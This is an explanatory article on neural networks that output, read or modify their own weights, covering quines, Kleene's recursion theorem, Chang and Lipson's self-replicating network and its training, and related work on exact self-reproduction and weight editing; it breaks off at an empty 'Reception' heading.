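# Neural networks that read, output or modify their own weights

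## What does it mean for a neural network to refer to its own weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Together with the network's architecture (the fixed arrangement of its parts), the weights determine what it computes. In nearly all uses, the network's inputs and outputs are about something other than its weights, such as images, text or game positions. A small line of research, running from the early 1990s to late 2026, studies networks that work on weights themselves. It includes networks that output their own weights, networks that rewrite their weights while they run, and language models that open and edit a file of weights, sometimes a copy of their own.

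### Weights, forward passes and training

A network sends numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that sorts pictures of animals. The weight from its "paw" unit to its "dog" unit is 18 and from "paw" to "human" is 0.2, because paws are good evidence of a dog and almost no evidence of a person. Biases are adjustable too, and count as weights here.

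Two weights and no biases are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the network take one number x and compute

output = w₂ × ReLU(w₁ × x)

With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, an input of 2 becomes 1 after the first weight and 3 after the second. One run from input to output like this is called a forward pass. During the pass, the weights act only as multipliers and don't change.

Training changes the weights. Suppose the network outputs 3 for the input 2, but the right answer is 5. The squared error is then (3 − 5)² = 4. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how steeply the error rises or falls as each weight increases. This slope is −24 for w₁ and −4 for w₂. The method then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. If the step is one hundredth of the slope, w₁ becomes 0.74 and w₂ becomes 3.04, and the next forward pass gives about 4.5. Large networks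 are trained the same way, with billions of weights and a great many examples. Software outside the network computes the slopes and overwrites the weights, and engineers usually freeze the weights before anyone uses the network.

### Weights as a program

People who study self-reference in networks compare weights to computer code. *Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) treats a network as a "differentiable computer program". The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) puts ordinary layered networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in a chapter on "parameterized programs". In this comparison, the weights are the source code and the architecture is the interpreter, the software that runs the code. Unlike ordinary code, a network is differentiable, so a small change to a weight usually changes the output only slightly,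 whereas one wrong character in a Python file will often stop it from running. Gradient descent works because of this property.

Some recent work treats weights literally as programs. Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, trained a "compiler" network of 4 billion weights that turns a plain-language description of a task, such as picking out the important lines in a log, into a small set of extra weights. A frozen network of 0.6 billion weights, the same for every task, acts as the interpreter that runs them. This small system matched a 32-billion-weight model that received the same tasks as prompts. A language model has also written weights directly, much as a programmer writes code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) recounts how Takehi and colleagues at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write a 20,486-weight network that plays a version of the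 video game Breakout, in a single reply and without being able to run code.

The comparison is incomplete for self-reference, because a Python program can put code in quotation marks and handle it as text without running it, but an ordinary network has no equivalent. In the forward pass above, 0.5 multiplied the input, but no part of the network received 0.5 as a value to work on. For the network to refer to that number, somebody has to build a channel that feeds it in, or find weights that the network's outputs happen to match.

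### Programs that contain themselves

Ordinary programs manage without a special channel. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code. The obvious way to write one fails, since a program that prints a quoted text is always longer than the text it quotes. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, makes the same point about Turing machines, the idealised computers of theory: a machine built to print the code of some machine M outputs M's code, and its own code is something else. Chang and Lipson give a Python program that gets round the difficulty in two lines:

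```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s. Inside the template, %r marks a gap for a value, to be shown with its quotation marks, \n is a line break, and %% stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above. The program therefore needs to quote only the template, and it rebuilds the rest of its text by using the template twice, once as instructions and once as data.

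Quines are a special case of a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. In plain words: any program can be written so that it obtains its own code. Hadzilacos explains it through an imaginary instruction, GetSelf, which hands a program its own text. Printing that text gives a quine, but the program may equally measure it, search it, or run it on a smaller input. More exactly, for any program T that takes two inputs, there is a program R such that

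R(x) = T(code of R, x)

for every x. As Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, points out, Kleene stated and proved this in the last two lines of a section of a short note. The proof needs one tool: an operation S(p, a) that takes a program p and returns the same program with its first input fixed at a. Write a program E that, on inputs t and x, computes T(S(t, t), x). Now let R be S(E, E). Running R on x is the same as running E on E and x, which gives T(S(E, E), x), and S(E, E) is R.

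According to Moschovakis, the proof of Kleene's theorem assumes that every computable function has a program in the language, and that fixing an input of a program yields another program in the same language. A network with a fixed number of weights meets neither condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that any given architecture has a setting of the weights that reproduces itself.

Sometimes a solution exists anyway. The two-weight network has only one output, so it can't produce both weights at once. Instead, we can number the weights and require that the input 1 produce w₁ and the input 2 produce w₂. For positive weights this means w₁w₂ = w₁ and 2w₁w₂ = w₂, which w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1 satisfy exactly. With these weights, the network is a neural network quine, a network that outputs its own weights. The only other solution is the zero quine, in which both weights and every output are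 zero, and it is trivial in the same way as an empty program that prints nothing.

### Reading, outputting and modifying

A neural network can refer to its own weights by reading, outputting or modifying them, and it may do one without the others. It reads its weights when it receives their current values as input. It outputs them when one or more forward passes produce those values. It modifies them when something it produces changes them.

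The two-weight quine only outputs its weights. So does the much larger network that Chang and Lipson trained, though its output is approximate. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model with 27 billion weights can read its own weight values by writing Python code. The classic design for modifying weights comes from Schmidhuber's *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (1993). Some of that network's output units select one of its own connections, and another sets an amount to add to that connection's weight. The network can change a weight this way without reading its current value, though Schmidhuber also gave it a way to read its weights.

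Networks also differ in where they get information about their weights. A network with granted access can look its weights up through a channel that its designers supply. If it has a stored self-description instead, it can produce its weights without looking, because what it has learned encodes them. The computer scientist John Case draws much the same distinction for machines in general in *Machine Self-Reference*. As an example of what is here called granted access, Case imagines a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror, sees its own program in the reflection and copies it onto a board. Without a mirror, a program can build a description of itself by a mechanism that Case compares to how single-celled organisms replicate. Neither method leads to an infinite regress of copies inside copies, because the robot's finished copy is on the board, outside the robot, much as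 a quine's is on the screen.

Schmidhuber's network is given access to its own weights through a lookup channel, which returns the current value however often the weights change. Chang and Lipson's network instead stores a description of its weights in those same weights. A training step that improves the description therefore also changes the weights being described, so Chang and Lipson had to train the network against a target that changed with every update.

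It also matters whether a system changes the weights it is running on or a copy of them. Schmidhuber's network changes its running weights, and the change takes effect at the next time step, so after a bad change the network has to keep running on the damaged weights. The model in Fan and colleagues' experiments edits a copy. Its own running weights never change, and an edit affects only the test runs that the model requests, so it can examine a failed edit with undamaged weights and withdraw it. The drawback is that after the first edit the copy is no longer quite the same network as the model editing it.

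Other systems act on a different network. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which replicates the MIT work with Anthropic's Claude, describes one such case. Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of a small network that steered a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. Astra changed about 6,000 of the 171,664 weights (3.5%), and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. This takes skill with weights but involves no self-reference. In 1993, Schmidhuber declined to call earlier systems in which one network adjusted another "self-referential", because they always contained some weights that only ordinary gradient descent could change.

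| System | What it does with weights | How it gets them | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's 1993 design | reads and modifies | granted access | its own, while running |
| Chang and Lipson's network | outputs | stored self-description | its own |
| The 27-billion-weight model of Fan and colleagues | reads and modifies | granted access | a copy of its own |
| GPT-6 Astra with the car network | reads and modifies | supplied as text | another network's |

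### Why the question matters

Much of the theoretical interest comes from work on agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and can in principle hold all of it in mind, with an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand. A fully detailed model of that world would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head." The agent still has to represent itself somehow, because it needs to predict its own future behaviour.

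Quines get around only part of the problem. A quine can produce a complete copy of its code because it has somewhere outside itself to put the copy, but what the code will do still has to be worked out. Demski and Garrabrant use quining to give an agent its own source code, and then show how the agent can still choose badly. It can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof about what it would receive in each case, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time, it proves that if it takes the $10 it will get nothing, and so it takes the $5. The proof is valid, and its conclusion is true because the agent never takes the $10 and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, guarantees that a long enough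 search will find this proof. The agent is an idealised theorem-prover, and there is no reason to expect a neural network to fail in the same way, but it had perfect access to its own code and chose worse because of how it used that code.

On the practical side, Chang and Lipson thought that self-replication might help a damaged system repair itself, and that studying it could help with computer security, for instance where an AI system should be able to run its code but not read it.

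Self-reference matters most when a network can modify its own weights. Fan and colleagues open with Alan Turing's 1947 remark that a machine could learn from experience by altering its own instructions. Ordinary training changes a network's weights, which serve as its instructions, by gradient descent, a rule that engineers choose and that nothing the network learns can replace. Schmidhuber's design was meant to loosen that restriction. If a network's weights determine how it changes them, then a change to the weights can alter how the network learns, and also how it alters its way of learning. The network still could not change one rule, that training must favour whatever leads to better evaluations. Demski and Garrabrant ask what happens to an agent's goals under this kind of self-improvement, and how the agent could be sure beforehand that a change won't alter them in ways it would not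 want.

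## Why can a network not simply print a full copy of itself?

The most direct design for a self-copying network would have one output for each weight, so that a single forward pass produced the complete list. This design fails for nearly all ordinary networks because each extra output adds more weights to copy. A network can still copy its weights over many passes, but it then needs a way to track which weight comes next.

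### The counting argument

Chang and Lipson point out that a dense last layer, in which every input connects to every output, has more weights than the network has outputs whenever the layer has more than one input. With A inputs and B outputs, it has A × B weights. With 100 inputs, this layer alone has 100 times as many weights as the network has outputs, and biases and earlier layers add more. Chang and Lipson also looked at two networks that generate images of handwritten digits, which use about 1 million and 12 million weights to produce 784 pixels.

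The case A = 1 is an exception. A single layer with one input, no biases and no activation function multiplies its input by each weight, so it outputs all its weights when the input is 1. This works for any weights, so the quine is about as trivial as the zero quine. Adding one bias or one earlier layer makes the weights outnumber the outputs again.

Reading all the weights at once leads to the same problem. A network that takes in n weights needs n inputs, and a dense first layer needs at least one weight for each input. If that layer has 100 units, it needs 100n weights, but the whole network was supposed to have only n. A single unit with n inputs would fit, but it would leave no weights for anything else. Given its own weights as input, it would output the sum of their squares. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (2022) gives this mismatch between the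 number of weights and the number of inputs as the reason it is hard for a network to process all its parameters "in a single activation step".

The counting argument assumes that each weight serves one connection and that the network runs once. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, breaks the first assumption by sliding a small filter across an image, so nine weights can produce hundreds of outputs. Recurrent networks, which feed the results of one step into the next, use the same weights at every step. Language models built on transformers also reuse their weights, running one forward pass for each token (a word or part of a word) and adding that token to the input of the next pass. The counting argument does not rule out such a network emitting a sequence longer than its own list of weights.

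Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, accepted the counting argument and had a recurrent network copy something smaller, the source code of the program that trains it. The network learned to write this code one character at a time. Each output became part of the input for the next character, so the network did not look at the code while writing it. Once the code was correct, the program saved it to a new file and ran it. The new program then trained a new network from random weights, so the source code was copied but the weights were not.

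*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, October 2026) describes a network that does output an exact copy of its own weights. Norton designed its 17,598 units by hand, without training. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1, every bias is a whole number, and a unit outputs 1 if its weighted inputs and bias add up to at least zero, and 0 otherwise. The units form a small computer with 256 bytes of memory and a single kind of instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. The computer can read a tape and emit one byte at a time. With a program of 27 instructions and the right tape, it runs for 1,664,939 steps and emits its own weights, its starting memory and the tape. The network has 68,730 parameters (nonzero weights and biases), and its description alone takes up 160,240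 bytes of the output.

A network can also avoid the counting problem without taking extra steps. *Dataflow Matrix Machines as a Model of Computations with Linear Streams* (Bukatin and Anthony, 2017) describes a network whose connections can carry whole matrices instead of single numbers. One unit, named Self, outputs the network's entire weight matrix at every step, and the network uses that output as its weights. The network can print all its weights in one step only because its designers made the weight matrix one of the values it handles.

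### Asking for one weight at a time

Chang and Lipson kept an ordinary dense network and changed the question. In coordinate addressing, the network receives the position of one weight and outputs the value of that weight. They took the idea from HyperNEAT, a 2009 method for evolving networks that describes each connection by a coordinate and a weight. If Θ is the list of weights and f is the function that the network computes with them, a quine has to satisfy

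f(c) = Θ_c for every position c.

One output is now enough, and a complete copy of 20,100 weights takes 20,100 forward passes.

The position needs a suitable code. The obvious choice is a plain number, but a network's output can change only so fast as its input changes. Mathematicians express this limit as a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

for all inputs x and y. Suppose we number 20,100 weights and squeeze the numbers into the range from 0 to 1. Neighbouring positions are then about 0.00005 apart. If one weight is −0.1 and the next is 0.1, which would be unremarkable, L has to be at least 4,000. Larger weights would raise L, but the network would have to output those larger weights too. Chang and Lipson show what happens in practice with a network of this kind: its predictions change gradually from one position to the next, while the true weights jump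 about.

Chang and Lipson therefore used one-hot codes. The code for position 7 is a list of 20,100 numbers in which the seventh is 1 and all the others are 0. Any two such codes are equally far apart, so no two weights are neighbours any more. But the input is now as long as the list of weights, and the counting argument applies to the first layer. Their first layer connects 20,100 inputs to 100 units and holds about 2 million numbers. If these also had to be copied, there would be about 2.03 million weights to address. Codes of that length would enlarge the first layer to 203 million numbers, and the same problem would recur at any network size.

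Chang and Lipson stopped the growth by filling the first layer with random numbers, which they fixed before training and left out of the copy. Multiplying a one-hot code by this layer's matrix picks out one row, so each position gets its own random label of 100 numbers. The trained part of the network learns to turn these labels into weights.

A network can refer to its own weights without a fixed projection if shorter codes label them. Fifteen binary digits can label 32,768 positions, and a first layer with 15 inputs and 100 units would have only 1,500 weights, few enough to include in the copy. *Constructing Organism Networks* uses only three numbers to identify a weight: its layer, the cell it leads into and its place among that cell's weights. But codes like these again give nearby weights similar labels, so the Lipschitz bound limits how much the network's outputs for them can differ.

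Researchers who train one network to output the weights of another have met the same difficulty. *NeRN* (2022) points out that weights lack the inherent smoothness found in images and videos. It changes the order in which the coordinate network predicts the other network's filters, so that similar filters follow one another. *Neural Metamorphosis* (2024) rearranges the weights themselves to make them smoother without changing the network's function. Neither method applies directly to a quine, because learning the new order would change the weights being sorted.

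### Does a copy without the projection count?

John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s what a self-reproducing machine needs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his design as three modules and a tape. A constructor builds any machine from its description, a copier duplicates a description without interpreting it, and a controller runs the other two. The tape holds a description of all three modules. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape, then has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and then attaches the other copy to the new machine. The description does not have to include itself, because the copier duplicates it.

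Chang and Lipson list von Neumann's requirements a little differently: a description of the replicator, a mechanism that copies descriptions, and a mechanism that embeds the copier in the replicator. They match these to the coordinate system, the function the network computes, and the fixed projection. The match is loose, because the coordinate system gives each weight's position but not its value. Von Neumann's tape also describes the whole machine, whereas the quine's output leaves out the projection, the loop that feeds in each position, and the software that would load the numbers into a new network. Schmidgall objects that neural quines are hardly true self-replicators, because "the total machinery necessary for replication does not exist within the replicator."

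Few things would meet that standard, however. A Python quine does not print the Python interpreter, and von Neumann's machine floats in a supply of ready-made parts. Norton's network outputs an exact description of itself, but a separate program has to turn the bytes back into a running network. Norton's second design does not need that program, because a fixed network stores other networks as data and runs them. The smallest self-copying network stored there has 143 simple units. It reads its description from a tape, builds a copy of itself in the next block of storage, copies the tape and passes control to the new copy. The fixed network still isn't copied, and it could not be stored in the same way because its own state is too large for the workspace it gives a stored network.

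Every replicator leaves something out, so it matters more whether the omitted part contains the weights the network has to output. A trained projection could easily contain them, because each position selects its own row of 100 numbers. One of those numbers could be the weight at that position, and the rest of the network would only have to pass it along. A random projection chosen in advance contains no information about the weights, so the network has to store their values in the part that it copies. Leaving out the random projection also omits little information, because a standard random-number generator can recreate its 2 million numbers from a short seed. Chang and Lipson's network therefore tries to output a full copy of its trained weights, though not of everything needed to run it.

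### Precision, reordering and size

A self-copying network also has to get every value right. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-reference over weights can only be approximate, because weights are numerical rather than symbolic, and the small errors add up when the process repeats. This is true of networks that learn to predict their weights. Even a good prediction, such as 0.4999 for a weight of 0.5, puts an error in the copy, and a network built from that copy starts with the error.

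Some networks can print a full copy of themselves. A computer stores each weight as a fixed number of bits, which a program can copy exactly, and Norton's network shows that a network can do the same. The total that reaches each of its units is a whole number, so a disturbance of less than one half never changes an output. Norton calculated that if random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 disturbs every total, the chance of any error in the whole self-copying run is at most about one in a trillion. At 0.10, the network failed after 143 bytes. A version with three copies of every unit finished the run correctly even at 0.25.

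The order of the units causes a different problem. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to change a network's weights without changing what it computes. The best known is to swap two units in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), together with all their connections. A hidden layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, and each gives the same function with a different list of weights.

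At most one of the weight lists that compute the same function can be a quine. The function determines the network's output for every position, so only one list of weights can match those outputs. For example, the two-weight quine has w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the function unchanged, so the network still outputs 0.5 for position 1 and 1 for position 2. But its weights are now 1 and 0.5, so it is no longer a quine.

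A stored self-description therefore has to encode the order of the network's units, even though that order affects nothing else the network does and cannot be inferred from its behaviour on other tasks. For many practical purposes, a copy with its units in another order would work just as well, but the self-replicating loss that Chang and Lipson minimise compares weights position by position and would count such a copy as almost entirely wrong.

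Large language models are also too big to print out easily. The model that Fan and colleagues studied has 27 billion weights. Even at one token per weight, a full printout would fill 27,000 context windows (the text a model can take into account at once) of a million tokens each. At 100 tokens a second, it would take more than eight years. The context window doesn't strictly limit the length of the output, because a model can keep writing after the earliest tokens have left the window, and it could track its place with an 11-digit counter. But it would still need a source for the 27 billion values. The Python access that Fan and colleagues gave their model avoids the problem, because the model doesn't have to read all the weights as text.

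### What a programming language adds

Norton's 27-instruction program uses its tape twice, as an ordinary quine uses its template. It first decodes the tape into the network's weights and starting memory, then rewinds the tape and copies it unchanged. A 21-instruction program omits the second reading. It can make the network output its own weights, but not the memory and tape needed to restart the process.

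A programming language provides a place to hold a program as data, which an ordinary forward pass lacks, and an interpreter to run it. Just as important, it lets the program grow. Someone who wants a quine that also plays chess can add the chess code and lengthen the description to match. Zhang and colleagues note that each new function has to appear twice, in the working part and in the description. In Norton's smallest example, the working part takes up 3,718 bits and the description another 3,150. A network with a fixed number of weights cannot grow to fit the description.

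Kleene's recursion theorem depends on that room. For some fixed architectures, though, a theorem from a different branch of mathematics guarantees a quine. Suppose that the last step of the network is the logistic function,

1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. Take a list of weights between 0 and 1, and replace each one with the network's prediction of it. The new list also lies between 0 and 1, and it varies continuously with the old one. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any continuous map from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. Here that point is a list of weights that the network outputs exactly. It cannot be the zero quine, because the logistic function never gives zero. With a single weight and an input of 1, the solution is about 0.659.

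Brouwer's theorem shows only that some self-describing weights exist, and they might be useless for any other purpose, whereas Kleene's theorem covers programs for any task. For an architecture of fixed size, neither theorem solves the problem of finding weights that describe themselves and also do something useful.

The recursion theorem does apply when a network runs programs instead of being the program. Norton cites earlier work in which a transformer with fixed weights, run in a loop, executes programs that researchers place in its input. The weights serve as the interpreter. Because they are a finite list of numbers, a program in the input can include a description of them and print them along with its own text. The self-reference belongs to the network and the program together, since the same weights would print something else if given another program.

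Strictly, the theorem also requires unlimited memory, which no physical network has. Bukatin and Anthony (2018) note in *Dataflow Matrix Machines and V-values* that recurrent networks can carry out any algorithm if they have unbounded memory. Their own design allows for an unlimited supply of units, of which only finitely many have nonzero weights at any time, so the network can add memory as it runs. A single self-copying program needs only a large enough finite memory.

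Zhang and colleagues hold that in agents, which combine a language model with ordinary code, Kleene's theorem applies fully to the code but only approximately to the model's weights. Code can still treat a weight file as exact data. If a language model is given Python and a file of its own weights, it can copy all 27 billion of them without error using a script of a few lines, even if it has learned nothing about their values.

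## How is a network trained to output its own weights?

Under coordinate addressing, a perfect copy requires

f(c) = Θ_c for every position c.

Each position gives one equation and each weight is one unknown, so a network with n weights has to satisfy n equations in n unknowns. Such a system may have many solutions, but they are usually isolated, meaning that a small step away from any one breaks at least one equation. A second task adds equations without adding unknowns, which leaves little freedom to do both well. This argument is only a heuristic, because the single layer described earlier, which multiplies an input of 1 by each of its weights, also has as many equations as unknowns, yet every possible list of weights satisfies them.

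### A quine with two weights

Two weights are enough to show how the equations behave. Give each position a fixed label, r₁ = 2 for the first weight and r₂ = 4 for the second, and let the network multiply the label by both weights:

f(c) = w₂ × w₁ × r_c

If p = w₁w₂, the two equations are 2p = w₁ and 4p = w₂. Multiplying them gives 8p² = p, so p is 0 or 1/8. The solutions for (w₁, w₂) are the zero quine, (0, 0), and a non-trivial quine, (0.25, 0.5).

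Now suppose the network must also output 1.2 for a label of 8. That requires p = 0.15, but non-trivial copying requires p = 0.125, so no choice of weights can do both. The network has to get the task wrong, copy itself inexactly, or do both to some degree. A larger network may have many quines, and one might suit the task, but someone would still have to find it.

One way to search for a quine is to replace a network's weights with its own predictions of them, which Chang and Lipson call regeneration. Regeneration leaves a quine unchanged. It turns any other pair of weights with product p into (2p, 4p), so the new product is 8p². If the product starts 1% below 1/8, it is about 2% below after one regeneration and about 4% below after two, so the non-trivial quine is unstable. Positive weights with a product below 1/8 shrink towards the zero quine, and those with a product above 1/8 grow without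 limit.

The table follows a run that starts at (0.3, 0.3), whose product is 0.09. The loss is the self-replicating loss, the sum of squared differences between weights and predictions. The last column is this loss divided by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 0 for an exact copy and 1 for a network that predicts zero for every weight.

| Regenerations | Weights | Predictions | Loss | Loss relative to weights |
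|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.18, 0.36 | 0.018 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.36 | 0.130, 0.259 | 0.013 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.130, 0.259 | 0.067, 0.134 | 0.019 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.067, 0.134 | 0.018, 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.018, 0.036 | 0.0013, 0.0026 | 0.0014 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.0013, 0.0026 | 0.000007, 0.000014 | 0.000008 | 0.99 |

After five regenerations the loss is about 2,000 times smaller than at the start, but only because the weights have shrunk almost to zero. Relative to the size of the weights, the network's predictions are far worse than they were at the start. A low self-replicating loss therefore doesn't show that a network predicts its weights well unless we also know how large the weights are.

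### Chang and Lipson's experiment

In 2018 Chang and Lipson made what they believed was the first attempt to train a neural network to replicate itself. The trained part of their network, which followed the fixed random projection, had two hidden layers of 100 units and one output. Its 20,100 weights correspond to two 100 × 100 blocks and a last row of 100, with no biases. Every layer used the SeLU activation function, which slightly stretches positive inputs and flattens out for very negative ones. SeLU maps zero to zero, so the zero quine is a solution here too.

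Chang and Lipson used gradient descent to lower the self-replicating loss, which they called "a moving target" because every update also changes the right answers. Recomputing it after every update would have been expensive, so they worked in rounds, or epochs:

1. Save a copy of the current weights as the targets.
2. Shuffle the 20,100 positions into batches of ten.
3. For each batch, adjust the weights so that the predictions come closer to the saved targets.
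4. After all 2,010 batches, save the new weights as the next targets and measure the loss against them.

Within an epoch, the network learns to predict the weights it had when the epoch began. The two-weight example shows how this can get stuck. At (0.3, 0.3), the saved targets are 0.3 and 0.3, and the predictions are 2p and 4p. The loss for these targets is smallest at p = 0.09, which is already the network's value of p. The slope is therefore zero for both weights, and training stops with a loss of 0.018, although (0.3, 0.3) is not a quine. If the slope calculation also accounted for the movement of the targets, training would lower w₁ and raise w₂, towards (0.25, 0.5).

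Before training, Chang and Lipson's network had a loss of 90.16. They trained it for 30 epochs with each of six versions of gradient descent, which differ mainly in how they choose the size of each step. A version called Adamax did best. With Adagrad the loss rose instead of levelling off, and with RMSprop it exploded from the start. Over 100 epochs with Adamax, the loss fell as low as 32.10, about a third of its starting value.

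Chang and Lipson also tried hill-climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the change if the loss improves. Each epoch takes little compute because it needs no gradients, but hill-climbing took about 5,000 epochs to match what plain gradient descent reached in ten. It significantly improved the final result of plain gradient descent but not that of Adamax, which they took as a sign that Adamax had reached a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. Their hill-climbing also used saved targets, so it could have got stuck in the same places as gradient descent.

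### Why regeneration helped

Regeneration alone quickly turned the network into the zero quine, probably for the same reason as in the two-weight example, but with a stronger effect. The network computes each prediction through three layers of weights, so when the weights are small, halving all of them divides the predictions by roughly eight. Once the predictions are smaller than the weights, each regeneration shrinks the weights further.

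Chang and Lipson got their best result by alternating the two methods, with an epoch of Adamax before each regeneration. One round reduced the loss substantially, and after ten rounds it was 0.86. On visual inspection, the weights had not vanished and were of about the same order of magnitude as those in a normal network.

The two-weight example suggests why alternation can succeed where each method fails alone. Regeneration corrects the ratio between the weights but shrinks them, and training restores their size. From (0.3, 0.3), where training is stuck, one regeneration gives (0.18, 0.36). These weights are too small, but the second is now twice the first, as the equations require. Gradient descent in small steps, with frequently refreshed targets, then raises both weights until it gets stuck again near (0.265, 0.409). The next regeneration gives (0.217, 0.433), training moves the weights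 to (0.256, 0.454), and another regeneration gives (0.233, 0.466). Further alternation leads to (0.25, 0.5). Chang and Lipson did not establish that their larger network worked this way, but they compared regeneration to statistical shrinkage and found that the optimisation step kept the weights away from zero.

### How good was the copy?

Chang and Lipson also reported an average error per weight and a "self-replicating quotient".

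| Stage | Loss | Average error | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.16 | 0.067 | 5.41 (not reported; same formula) |
| Adamax, 100 epochs | 32.10 | 0.040 | 6.44 |
| Adamax with regeneration, ten rounds | 0.86 | 0.0065 | 10.06 |

Dividing the loss by 20,100 and taking the square root gives each error. For the last row, √(0.86 / 20,100) = 0.0065. This is the root-mean-square error, although Chang and Lipson call it the average absolute difference. The average absolute difference can't be larger than the root-mean-square error, so their copy may be slightly better than the figure implies.

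The quotient comes from *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009), in which Adams and Lipson argue that self-replication is a matter of degree and depends on a system's surroundings. They compare two nearly identical situations, one with the system and one without it. They divide how common sufficiently similar systems become in the first situation by how common they become in the second, and the score is the logarithm of that ratio. For a crystal, one might compare a supersaturated solution containing a tiny seed crystal with the same solution without it. A score of zero means the system's presence makes no difference to how many copies there are later.

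Chang and Lipson compared the accuracy of the network's copy with the chance that a random network would do as well. They assumed that a random network's outputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, which they called "a big assumption". They compared their score of 6.44 with published estimates of less than 0.69 for a set of self-replicating tiles and at least 46.05 for animals, and concluded that the network had "a certain amount of non-triviality".

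The comparison supports less than that, because both reported quotients equal −ln(loss / 20,100), which uses the mean squared error in place of a probability. By the same formula, the untrained network scores 5.41, and 100 epochs of Adamax added only about 1. Under the stated assumption, a random output has a chance of 0.08 of falling within 0.040 of a given weight, and 0.134 of falling within 0.067. The logarithms of these chances are about −2.5 and −2.0, so training made little difference by this measure too. Like the loss, the quotient also improves as the weights shrink, and it is infinite for the zero quine.

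Chang and Lipson's definition of a quine requires a loss of exactly zero, so none of these networks qualifies. They expected rounding errors to leave a trained network slightly above zero, but a loss of 32.10 is far more than rounding error, and they acknowledged that they seemed not to have reached their goal. They also pointed out that copying in nature is rarely perfect. An imperfect copy can still be called a copy, but an animal's offspring works despite the errors. Whether a network's copy would work depends on how large the errors are compared with the weights.

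The starting loss gives a rough estimate of the typical weight's size. An untrained network's predictions have little to do with its weights, so the loss is roughly the sum of the squared weights plus the sum of the squared predictions. The typical weight was therefore at most about 0.067. If the weights stayed around that size, the error after Adamax was 60% of a typical weight, too large for the result to count as a copy. The error after regeneration was about 10%, which is a recognisable copy with visible flaws. But if the typical weight had shrunk to 0.02, the regeneration error of 0.0065 would be about a third of it. Chang and Lipson's visual check makes severe shrinkage unlikely, though dividing the loss by the sum of the squared weights would have removed the doubt.

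### Copying and classifying digits

Chang and Lipson then trained a network to do something useful as well. They chose MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. One half of the 100 numbers entering the trained part now came from the position and the other half from the image, both through fixed random projections. Ten extra outputs gave a probability for each digit, which brought the total to 21,100 weights. The training loss was

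self-replicating loss + 0.01 × classification loss,

where the factor of 0.01 was meant to bring the two parts to a similar size.

After 30 epochs with Adamax, the network trained both to copy itself and to classify digits classified 90.41% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on the digits. The self-replicating loss fell in the first few epochs and then grew, so the network was already getting worse at copying itself when it reached 90.41%. When Chang and Lipson let the training run on, the self-replicating loss exploded while the classification loss settled down. They could not use regeneration to help, because predicting each weight now also required an image as input, and random inputs did not work well.

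Chang and Lipson concluded that the two objectives conflicted and that gradient descent favoured classifying the digits. They compared this to starving animals, whose bodies suppress reproduction in order to survive. The conflict is plausible because the copying equations leave the weights little freedom, but the growing copying loss is weaker evidence that gradient descent favours one task than it appears. The total loss also rose, even though the optimiser was meant to lower it. This can happen because each update lowers the loss against saved targets, which then change. Learning the digits changes the weights, and if the optimiser treats the targets as constants, its updates don't account for how much harder those changes make the copying. The loss had also risen under Adagrad when the network had no digits to classify. Separating a real conflict between the tasks from a side effect of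 the training method would require varying the factor of 0.01 and calculating slopes that include the movement of the targets.

Adding digit classification makes the zero quine a poor solution, because a network whose weights are all zero gives every image the same answer. Chang and Lipson thought that training's strong tendency towards the zero quine was a reason to give a self-copying network another task, and they speculated that replication in nature might also become trivial without another task.

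### Reception

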